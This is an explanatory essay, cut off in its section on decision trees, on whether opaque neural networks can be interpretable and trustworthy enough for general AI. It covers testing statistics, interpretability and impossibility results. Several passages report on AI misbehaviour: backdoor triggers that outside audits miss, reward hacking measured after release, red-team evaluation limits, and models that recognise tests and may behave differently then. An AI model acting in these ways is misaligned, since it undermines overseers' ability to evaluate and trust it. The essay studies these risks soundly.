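# Can black-box neural networks support general AI that is also interpretable and trustworthy?

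## The argument against black-box networks, in four premises

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Developers can inspect every number inside a network, but nobody can explain in much detail why it produced a given output. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Critics argue that people must be able to check any system that makes forecasts and acts on them in medicine or transport, and that general AI should therefore use some other design. Some defenders reply that good results are enough. Others expect that researchers will eventually learn to interpret the networks, or doubt that any equally capable design would be easier to interpret.

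The dispute is about general-purpose networks at the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Developers train a general-purpose network on broad data and use it for many tasks, without designing any structure by hand for each one. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. An AGI-level system matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, also requires long-term memory, so that a system does not keep repeating mistakes, and some capacity to plan, but treats consciousness as optional.

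Sublime argues that current networks are a poor basis for AGI because of what they cannot do. This objection is separate from opacity, since a network could pass every test of ability without anyone being able to explain its behavior. It has also held up less well than the objection to opacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that networks solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Later systems are considerably more capable.

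### How training produces a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the network does. A large network has billions of them.

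Training usually starts from random weights. Suppose a developer wants a network that continues text. The training program feeds in "The capital of France is", and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. If "Paris" gets only 20%, the program expresses the shortfall as a single number, the error E. It then calculates, for every weight at once, how E would change if that weight increased slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it changes each weight w to w − η · ∂E/∂w, where η controls the step size.

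Each step changes very little, so developers repeat it over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. They then refine the model, for example by training it further on chosen examples of a task, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others (reinforcement learning). Nobody decides what any particular weight should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this method with success on tasks that were difficult for earlier hand-programmed and rule-based systems, but also describes the inner workings of the resulting models as "poorly understood".

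In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a colleague's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". He contrasts them with a delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a network summarises a financial document, no line of code explains why it uses one word rather than another.

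Anyone who has the weights can exactly reproduce the arithmetic that leads from prompt to output. It is true but unhelpful to say that the network wrote "Paris" because billions of multiplications and additions gave "Paris" the highest score. A person who asks why wants a much shorter explanation that also applies to the next prompt. The network may have stored a fact about France, or it may favour whichever city appears most often near the country's name. Both explanations fit this prompt but predict different outputs on others, and a list of weights does not directly show which is right.

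The difficulty is older than language models. Scientific American describes a Humvee that Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer. On each trip, he trained the system for a few minutes and then let it drive. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel in time. Although he had programmed the system himself, working out where it had gone wrong became part of his thesis.

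### What people mean by "black box"

People call a system a black box for at least three reasons: its owner keeps it secret, it is too complicated for anyone to follow, or the people studying it can see only its inputs and outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for a human to comprehend and for proprietary ones. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes secrecy from the opacity that comes with machine learning and its scale, and adds technical illiteracy, which depends more on the reader than on the system.

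The outside-only meaning of "black box" comes from software testing and security. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* to grade how much access an auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights and activations (the numbers that units pass on while the network runs), and lets the auditor retrain it. An auditor may also get background material such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

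A model can be secret, hard to understand, or both. A simple credit-scoring formula can be a black box because the lender refuses to publish it. A developer can publish a network's weights, giving every auditor white-box access, but the network's reasons for an output stay as obscure as before. The argument against black-box networks concerns the difficulty of understanding them, not secrecy. In this sense, a black box, or opaque network, is a model whose reasons for an output people cannot state in terms they understand, even if all its weights are visible.

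An exchange from 2023 shows how easily the meanings get mixed up. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had published an essay, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and repeatedly called AI systems white boxes, unlike human brains. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was far more pessimistic about the risk but tired of arguing about the word. Byrnes proposed that everybody drop both "black box" and "white box" and state directly what they mean, and offered two statements that all sides should be able to accept:

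- If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to give a satisfying, intuitive answer to why it did not answer "banana". If an airplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably find out why fairly quickly.
- Anyone who trains a language model can view all of its weights and activations and can change the weights by gradient descent. Nobody can do this with a brain, even a mouse's.

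"Decades" was a rough guess, and by 2025 Amodei reported that researchers had traced the steps behind a few simple answers. The contrast with airplanes still holds for most outputs. Belrose, replying under the post, based the case on "white-box optimization", in which developers adjust a network's weights directly instead of relying on incentives or carefully worded prompts. That is compatible with both of Byrnes's statements, since a developer can adjust a network to behave better without knowing how it produces that behaviour. Changing the vocabulary does not settle the disagreement over whether such adjustment is enough.

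### The premises, and who holds them

No single text gives the whole case against building general AI on opaque networks, so the version below is a reconstruction from writers who each defend part of it. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, comes closest to defending all of it, arguing that engineers need a workable theory of any device they certify.

1. **The requirement.** A system that predicts and acts in serious matters must let people check its model of the world, its uncertainty and its aims, including for situations that nobody has tested.
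2. **The lack.** A general-purpose network does not offer this by itself.
3. **The failure of repair.** Methods that people apply after training cannot add enough of it.
4. **The alternative.** Another way of building AI does offer it, at comparable ability.

If all four hold, developers should build general AI for serious uses in that other way.

People on both sides of the wider dispute defend Premise 1. Worden thinks large networks are intrinsically unreliable. Amodei runs a company that sells them, but he also finds it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Watson and colleagues reject the requirement for clinical medicine. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, they think doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. But those averages come from patients who have already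 been measured, and Premise 1 matters most for cases unlike theirs.

People can learn a lot about a network by testing it from outside, which partly answers Premise 1. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that AI systems suit this kind of testing better than human institutions do. An auditor who suspects managers of discriminating in hiring cannot easily make them decide the same case repeatedly, but can query a program any number of times and see how it actually behaves. The paper presents this access as the minimum an auditor should have. Casper and colleagues explain that it may not be enough, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and outside tests have proved unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as hidden triggers that set off bad behaviour.

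Premise 2 is the least controversial. Worden and the safety report support it, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) supports it for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. Any world model such an agent has (a representation of how situations change and how actions affect them) is usually scattered across prompts, weights, stored data, tools and control code, which makes it hard to inspect or update. Pope and Belrose's claim that networks are white boxes bears more on Premise 1 than on Premise 2, given what they mean by the term. If training can reliably instil good aims, people may have less need to inspect them.

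Premise 3 has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, repair is impossible in principle. Worden holds that any theory of a network would be as complicated as its weights, and that further training only adds to what the theory has to cover. Rudin argues similarly that a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation, one produced after the fact by a separate method, would just duplicate the original model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This rules out a perfect explanation but leaves open whether an imperfect one could be good enough for a given use, which is the question Premise 3 concerns.

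The weaker version is about time. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares accepts that people could probably work out what goes on inside networks, but he sees a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them, and thinks research is too slow to give much hope of closing it. Amodei rejects the strong version. In an April 2025 essay, he bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years and said Anthropic aims to have methods by 2027 that can detect most problems in a model. But he also wrote that AI may advance too fast for those methods to arrive in time, which concedes a fair amount to Soares.

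The main defenders of Premise 4 are Rudin and Worden. Rudin argues that simple, readable models often do as well as complex ones on structured data (tables of meaningful quantities). Worden wants world models written as symbolic AI or conventional software. Worden would keep neural networks but surround them with this readable part, which would veto harmful outputs. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" are based on roughly the same idea.

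Premise 4 is the least supported of the four, because neither Rudin nor Worden has an AGI-level example to point to. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that interpretable models cannot adequately capture many real problems. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that the models given that name themselves need explaining. According to *From Digital Twins to World Models* (2026), developers often build world models from deep networks, which tends to make them black boxes too. Worden admits that a world model has to cover human society as well as physics, and calls this a "daunting research challenge".

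### What follows if only some premises hold

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that people should not let an opaque network predict and act unchecked in serious matters. They support caution, delay or a narrower range of uses. Recommending a different architecture also requires Premise 4, because without it the argument gives no better one to change to.

If Premise 3 fails instead, the sensible response is to fund research on interpreting networks and hold back the riskiest uses until it succeeds, which is close to Amodei's position. If Premise 3 fails but Premise 4 is true, developers have two acceptable routes and can choose between them on cost. If Premise 2 fails, networks already offer what people need. If Premise 1 fails, opacity is not a problem in itself, and a hospital could adopt a network based on its record, as it might adopt a drug that works for unknown reasons.

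The full conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats the four as independent, should give Premises 1 to 3 about a 51% chance of all being true (0.8³) and all four about 41% (0.8⁴). They can therefore find each premise likely and still think the argument for a new architecture probably fails.

The premises are probably not independent, since they all depend on how much checking Premise 1 requires. If people must be able to follow the whole computation from input to output, Premises 2 and 3 are easy to defend, but Premise 4 becomes very hard, because an AGI-level alternative would have to pass the same test. If people need only a trustworthy estimate of how often and how badly a system will fail, an alternative could pass more easily, but so might a network, given enough testing and some partial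 interpretation of its internal workings. The critics need a standard between these two that trained networks cannot meet but some equally capable design can.

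## Trustworthiness: what a system that predicts and decides must offer

How much checking Premise 1 requires depends on the decision that a system has to make.

### The decision rule

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the action with the highest expected value. For each available action a, a system lists the possible outcomes o, multiplies the value V(o) of each one by the probability that it would follow if somebody took that action, and adds up the products:

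EV(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · V(o)

It then picks the action with the highest total. The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone makes a happen rather than just observing it. Few AI systems compute this sum explicitly, and a language model carrying out a task just produces one step after another. But most bad choices come from getting some part of the sum wrong, so the rule is a useful guide to what people would need to check.

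The probabilities have to be causal. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, half of them severely, and a drug halves the risk of death, from 40% to 20% in severe cases and from 4% to 2% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 400 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones. On average, 82 of the 500 treated patients die, compared with 56 of the 500 untreated patients, because the treated patients were sicker. A network trained on records that omit severity could forecast both death rates perfectly and pass any test on further records from the same hospital. If it applied the rule, it would withhold the drug from everybody. Of the next 1,000 patients, 220 would die, compared with 110 if all of them had received the drug.

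The probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that events to which the system gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 unit of value by waiting and 1,000 by hitting someone. It should wait whenever the chance of a collision is above one in 1,000. If it estimates one in 2,000 when the true chance is one in 200, it drives on and loses 5 units on average to save 1. Calibration is not enough, because a robot that always estimated the risk as the average accident rate would be well calibrated but unable to tell a dangerous crossing from a safe one.

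Choosing the highest total also favors options whose value the system has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth zero, and the system's estimates of their value are off by a random amount, typically about 1. The system will pick the plan that looks best, which will seem to be worth about 3.2. Because of this effect, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, a model can be accurate about most actions and badly wrong about the ones it recommends.

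V(o) stands for the system's aims, which people cannot always work out from its choices. A system that accepts a loss of 1 to avoid some harm may rate the harm as a loss of 100 with a 1% chance, or a loss of 10 with a 10% chance. It behaves the same either way until it gets better information about the odds. So people need to state the aims, or at least some limits on them, and have reason to think that the system follows them.

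Finally, people need to be able to notice a mistake, find which part of the sum caused it, and fix that part before the mistake does much more damage. In the hospital example, the remedy is better causal data, and changing the value placed on a life would not help. Correction works only if people can survive the first mistake and somebody can stop the system.

Interpretability is not among these demands. A hospital could test a system's causal predictions with a randomised trial and check its calibration by comparing its forecasts with results. The critics therefore also need to argue that testing a system without looking inside it cannot provide enough evidence that it is trustworthy.

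### Why engineers can rely on a few tests

Worden offers such an argument, based on how engineers have certified machines for 200 years. Ten successful tests alone are weak evidence about the thousands of situations in which a device will be used. Worden argues that engineers can rely on them because they test a theory of the device, an account of which outputs follow from which inputs that is short enough to reason with. If the tests support the theory, engineers can apply it to cases they haven't tested. They can also use it to rule out situations that don't need testing. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it runs on rails and very rarely leaves them, so engineers don't have to test it on a beach.

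Worden judges a theory by comparing the number of bits needed to state it with the number of bits of test data it accounts for. A short theory that explains a lot of data scores well. Worden thinks the only possible theory of a neural network is as long as its list of weights, and a theory that long would need more test data than anyone could collect.

Worden imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even after it passes 120 tests, an engineer cannot be confident about the next answer, because each entry is a separate fact that could be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because its designers can prove that its method works for every pair of numbers.

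This is right about proof but too pessimistic about estimating failure rates. If the 120 problems are a random sample of those that users will enter, they are good evidence that the table fails on fewer than about 2.5% of users' problems, however the table was produced. Pollsters similarly extrapolate from 1,000 voters to a country without a theory of how each voter thinks. Worden accepts something close to this for particular uses, and would count a self-driving taxi as safe if it had a better expected record than human drivers and nobody could sabotage it, but expects a competent safety engineer to find plenty of objections.

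The claim that a network has no theory shorter than its weights is also an assumption. A network that had learned the ordinary method of multiplication might have a fairly short one, and experiments on networks trained to play board games suggest that some contain compact models of the game. Still, nobody yet has a theory for most of what a large network does, so testers have to work without one.

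### How many tests it takes

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. A system that fails in a fraction p of cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests, and this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred tests without a failure therefore give a bound of 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests, and a chatbot that failed at that rate while answering a billion questions a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

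*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to the prompt sets developers use to try to provoke harmful outputs. If a model passes all 520 prompts in one widely cited set, its harm rate is at most 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. The next table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a known harm rate passes every test.

| True harm rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
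|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. A test of that size would nearly always expose a harm that occurs once in 100 uses, but would usually miss one that occurs once in 10,000. These estimates overstate detection because they assume the questions are independent, and real test sets contain many rewordings of the same request. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group are weakly correlated (0.1), 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

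Releasing a system is a decision under uncertainty, and Kaur calculates how much evidence is enough from how bad each kind of error would be. For example, a regulator might think a system is equally likely to do harm at some worrying rate or at half that rate, and consider a wrongful release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator should then ask for 915 tests without harm if the worrying rate is 1%, 92,097 if it is one in 10,000, and about 9.2 million if it is one in a million.

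Testers can do better by hunting for failures. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One such campaign that finds nothing is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. These percentages are illustrative. To measure real ones, testers have to try their methods on a model known to have the fault. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate.

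### Situations that the tests leave out

The 3/n bound applies only to the kinds of situation the tests came from. It can be badly misleading under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on.

A system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 99% of real cases are of familiar kinds, on which the system never fails. The other 1% are of a kind that nobody tested, and the system fails on 10% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.10, or one in a thousand. A developer who ran three million tests on the familiar kinds and saw no failures would quote a bound of one in a million, which is a thousand times too low. A random sample of 3,000 real cases would have had a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If the untested kind grew from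 1% to 20% of use, the same system's failure rate would rise to 2%.

A system that acts can cause such a shift itself. The hospital network was trained on records in which doctors decided who got the drug. Once the network decides, the treated patients are a different group, and its old forecasts no longer apply to them. People also give a more capable agent tasks they would never have given its predecessor.

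When testers can sample from real use, they can estimate how likely they are to meet a new kind of failure. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. If tests keep turning up new kinds of failure, many more probably remain. They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, sorting the failures into 538 kinds. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. The method can allow for differences between testing and use, but only if testers know how much more or less common each task will be in use, and if the difference has a known limit. It therefore doesn't cover the worst case, in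 which nobody knows what the new situations will be.

How well tests of a network predict its behavior in real use is partly an empirical question, and some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. They compared how often the new model misbehaved in these replays with how often it did so after release. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. These results are hard to reconcile with Worden's claim that nobody can ever extrapolate with confidence from tests of a network.

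Some of the misses were large, however. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour it calls calculator hacking (a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way it is scored in training). The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that worked slightly differently. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they usually did better where a rate had changed a lot. The team also aimed to detect new misbehaviour only down to about three cases per 100,000, and mainly in ordinary chats, which are much easier to replay than the work of an agent that spends a month on one job.

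All these calculations assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. The experiment measured whether models can spot a test when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted and act on it.

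If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, only the tests it failed to recognise would count as evidence. If it recognised 80% of them, three million clean tests would count as at most 600,000, and the bound would rise from one in a million to at least five in a million. If it recognised all of them, there would be no bound. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may misbehave when it can tell that a simulated action has no consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that such tests can still be informative but that developers should draw narrower claims from them. More realistic tests also help. Models suspected a test about as often in the replayed ChatGPT conversations as in real traffic, and far less often than in conventional tests.

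### The case for trusting behaviour alone

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen treats an AI system as a tool, a function that always gives the same output for the same input (counting any random numbers as part of the input). Trusting the system means expecting it to fulfil a particular contract. The contract specifies which inputs the system will receive, which tasks matter and what counts as success, and it can cover fairness or privacy as well as accuracy. Support for that expectation comes from what Shen calls behaviour certificates, each of which pairs evidence with a conclusion about what the model will do. Examples include a test result and a proof that the order of the inputs never affects the output of a certain design.

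Shen then ranks how much access a person has to a model:

- At level 0 the person does not know that the model exists.
- At level 1 the person knows about it but can run it only in limited ways.
- At level 2 the person can run it at will.
- At level 3 the person can also see how it works.

Trust depends on predictions of behaviour, and anyone at level 2 can collect evidence about behaviour on any task and any data. So level 2 is enough for trust, even without interpretability. Interpretability alone is not enough, at least for complicated systems. Programmers read the code of large programs but also test them, and regulators want trials of a drug however good the theory behind it.

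Shen's best examples come from medicine. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, without knowing how the machines work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop as they come to trust it. Shen also describes a failure in which developers of early medical networks tested them on one hospital's patients and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. Shen thinks this conclusion was too broad, and that developers should draw narrower ones and test on relevant data.

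Interpretability also has drawbacks. Explanations can be wrong, so people have to decide whether to trust them as well as the model. Shen cites experiments in which people relied more on transparent models than on black boxes, even when the transparent ones performed worse, and were less able to correct those models' mistakes. Shen considers an opaque model more trustworthy than a readable one if it fulfils the contract better.

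This argument is persuasive for medical devices, but the examples fit an AGI-level agent badly. An electrocardiogram machine is a black box to the doctor but not to the engineers who designed it. They have the sort of theory that Worden asks for, and the doctor benefits from it without knowing the theory. A closer comparison would be a machine that no engineer could explain.

The full requirement for a pacemaker is that it keep the patient's heart beating at a suitable rate. The patient can check this within seconds during normal use, and the pacemaker cannot detect the check. By contrast, nobody can list all the situations that an agent managing a company's purchasing for a year will meet. A bad decision may come to light only months later, when it is too late to reverse, and the agent may be able to distinguish an audit from an ordinary working day.

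Shen's assumption that a system is a repeatable function also becomes less useful. It still holds in principle if "input" includes everything the agent has read, remembered and done, plus the state of every website it visits. But nobody can recreate all of that, so testers can't run the agent on the inputs that matter, however many times they run it.

The argument also has a gap. A person who can run a model at will can gather evidence and form an estimate, but the estimate may not be precise enough to act on. Shen concedes that reaching trust this way can take "enormous effort", and for a harm with a rate of one in a million, that means millions of realistic tests.

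Shen also concedes that interpretability has advantages when data are scarce or when people struggle to specify what they want. An AGI-level agent would often work under these conditions, where Shen thinks interpretability helps most. Interpretability is also particularly good at revealing faults. In one of Shen's examples, researchers found that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so it would probably fail to recognise the sauce when no spoon was present.

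Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form than its strongest defenders want. A record of good behaviour can be enough to justify trusting a narrow device whose failures show up quickly and do limited damage. For an agent that acts in unfamiliar situations, where a rare failure could be disastrous, people need a reason to expect good behaviour beyond the cases they have tested. A complete understanding of the agent would provide that reason, but a partial understanding of the mechanisms that matter most, or a proven limit on what the agent can do, might also be enough.

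### A limit that applies to every design

Someone might want more than this and require a system that is never wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no system can meet that standard, have people's trust and also match people at everything, given strict definitions of each:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
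- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a program that refers to itself. Suppose a system A judges whether programs eventually stop, and a program G runs A to check whether G itself stops. G then runs forever if A outputs "yes" and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

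If A answers yes, G keeps running, and if A answers no, G stops, so either answer would be wrong. If A is safe, it must therefore answer "don't know", and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never answer yes. The full proof also covers systems that behave randomly or do not always finish. It adapts Kurt Gödel's proof that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system, and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

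Teaching A the answer to this one problem does not help, because the improved system has a new G. People have the advantage here only because their verdict does not affect what G does. A program that consulted a particular person the way G consults A could trap that person too. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and their proof works only for people who already assume that A is safe.

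The theorem applies to every architecture because, as Panigrahy and Sharan note, A can be any program, including a language model. Hand-written symbolic world models and programs that check other programs are also subject to it, so it gives no reason to replace networks with something else. Allowing for uncertainty does not avoid the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also considered systems that always finish and whose stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always has to abstain.

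The practical effect is much smaller than the original title suggests. The published version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026), replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better. An AGI-level system in the usual sense could answer "don't know" about G and still match skilled people on most tasks, and a hospital would lose nothing from that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that self-referential problems like this may become less artificial as AI systems become more general.

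Self-modification creates a more practical difficulty. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), people can certify a general system as it is at one moment, but no algorithm can extend that certificate to cover changes the system makes to itself. This also holds whatever the system is made of. Developers can respond by restricting those changes or rechecking the system after each one. A network whose weights stay fixed between releases could be easier to certify in this respect than a symbolic system that rewrites its own rules. However, an agent that keeps notes and acts on them later can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same.

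## Interpretability: what it means to understand a model

A partial understanding of an agent might justify trusting it in untested situations, depending on what people understand about it. A customer who receives a letter explaining why a bank refused their application knows something about the bank's model, and so does an engineer who can carry out every step of its calculation. But both may be unable to predict what the model will do with the next applicant.

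In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers often called one kind of model more interpretable than another without defining the word, and that those who explained why they wanted interpretability gave different reasons. Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency from explanations that people produce afterwards.

### Four meanings of the word

A very small model makes the meanings easier to compare. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. A program learned its three rules from data:

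- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Anyone can work out in a few seconds what it predicts for a 30-year-old with one prior offence. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can use an input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A large language model fails this test because it does billions of multiplications for each word.

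A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The arrest model is decomposable because age and prior offences mean something to a judge. An equally short model would not be if its inputs were anonymous or were complicated mixtures of other variables. Even a meaningful part can mislead. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who mistook a positive weight for the effect of the vaccine might conclude that vaccination causes flu.

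Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on a dataset nobody has seen yet. This guarantee is useful to someone who has to retrain a model regularly, although the best solution may still be a poor one. Mathematicians have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

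Post-hoc explanation means accounting for a model's output after the fact, for example by listing similar past cases, highlighting part of an image or training a second model to write a justification. Lipton points out that humans are interpretable only in this way. Nobody can follow the computation in a colleague's brain, and the reasons a colleague gives may not be the real ones. Admissions officers, for instance, have attributed decisions to "leadership" when those decisions reflected an applicant's race or gender.

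A model can do well on one of these meanings and badly on another. Linear models have predictable training, but to match the performance of a network, which can often work with raw data, they often need inputs so heavily processed that they no longer mean much to people. The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than networks is therefore hard to assess until someone specifies which meaning they intend.

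### Interpretable models and explained models

Rudin makes a different distinction, between interpretable models and explained ones. An interpretable model has a form restricted to make it useful to people or consistent with what they know about the subject. For example, it might be required never to predict lower risk as some variable rises. The form depends on the field, so Rudin offers no general definition. An explained model is a black box paired with a second, simpler model that imitates most of its outputs.

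Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to this second model. If it matched the black box everywhere, the black box would be unnecessary. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user usually can't tell which cases those are. They may well be the unusual cases, where people most need an explanation.

The objection works against explanations meant to replace the whole model, but a narrower explanation can be completely accurate without making the model unnecessary. Suppose a bank's network refuses every applicant who has missed more than five payments, whatever else is true of them. That rule is a completely accurate explanation of many refusals, but the bank would still need the network to decide the other applications. So Rudin's argument supports Premise 3 less than it first seems to, although researchers still have to find such explanations and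 show that they hold.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs without being faithful, that is, without describing the computation that produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that used only those two factors could produce scores that an imitation using race would match fairly well. COMPAS may not use race at all. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

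Networks can differ in this way even on the same simple task. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes research on networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Some used a familiar method that the researchers call the Clock algorithm. Others used a less intuitive one, the Pizza algorithm, or something more complicated. An explanation based on the Clock algorithm would correctly predict a Pizza network's answers but be wrong about how the network works. That could matter if the two methods failed on different inputs.

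Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by interfering with the network's computation. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Someone proposes that it adds the first two, stores the subtotal in a particular group of units and then adds the third. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the subtotal should be 4 and the answer 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the subtotal should be 9. The tester runs the network on 1, 3 and 5 but overwrites that group of units with their values from the run on 4, 5 and 6. If the group stores the subtotal, the network should now output 9 + 5 = 14. If it still outputs the original answer, 9, the explanation is wrong about those units, even though it predicted every ordinary answer. One success is weak evidence, so testers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs.

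An explanation can also be too vague to fail such a test. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but they don't show what the network does with those parts. Rudin shows maps for a photograph of a husky that look essentially the same whether they are meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

### Large trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer at an endpoint, or leaf. People often give it as the standard example of an interpretable model, and a tree with ten leaves is interpretable. A doctor using a balanced tree with a million leaves would answer only about 20 questions per patient, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and could follow any one decision in a couple of minutes. But reading the whole tree, at ten seconds a leaf, would take nearly 350 eight-hour days.

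Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of the whole model and one for the work behind a single prediction. A deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network, but it still has the advantage that a computer can search it. If a hospital wants to know whether the tree ever recommends a certain drug for pregnant patients, a program can check every leaf in about a second and give a definite answer, even if nobody understands the tree as a whole.

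Some researchers have tried to get this advantage for networks by converting them into trees. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) showed that the conversion can be exact and concluded that it makes the idea of a black box obsolete. The conversion works for networks whose units apply functions made of straight segments. The usual one is ReLU, max(0, z), which passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Each ReLU unit is therefore either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of its inputs. A tree can test each unit in turn and put the right sum at each leaf.

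Take a network with one input x that adds the outputs of two units, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1). Two units have four on-off combinations, but these two can't both be on, so the tree has three leaves:

- If x is greater than 1, output x − 1.
- If x is less than −1, output −x − 1.
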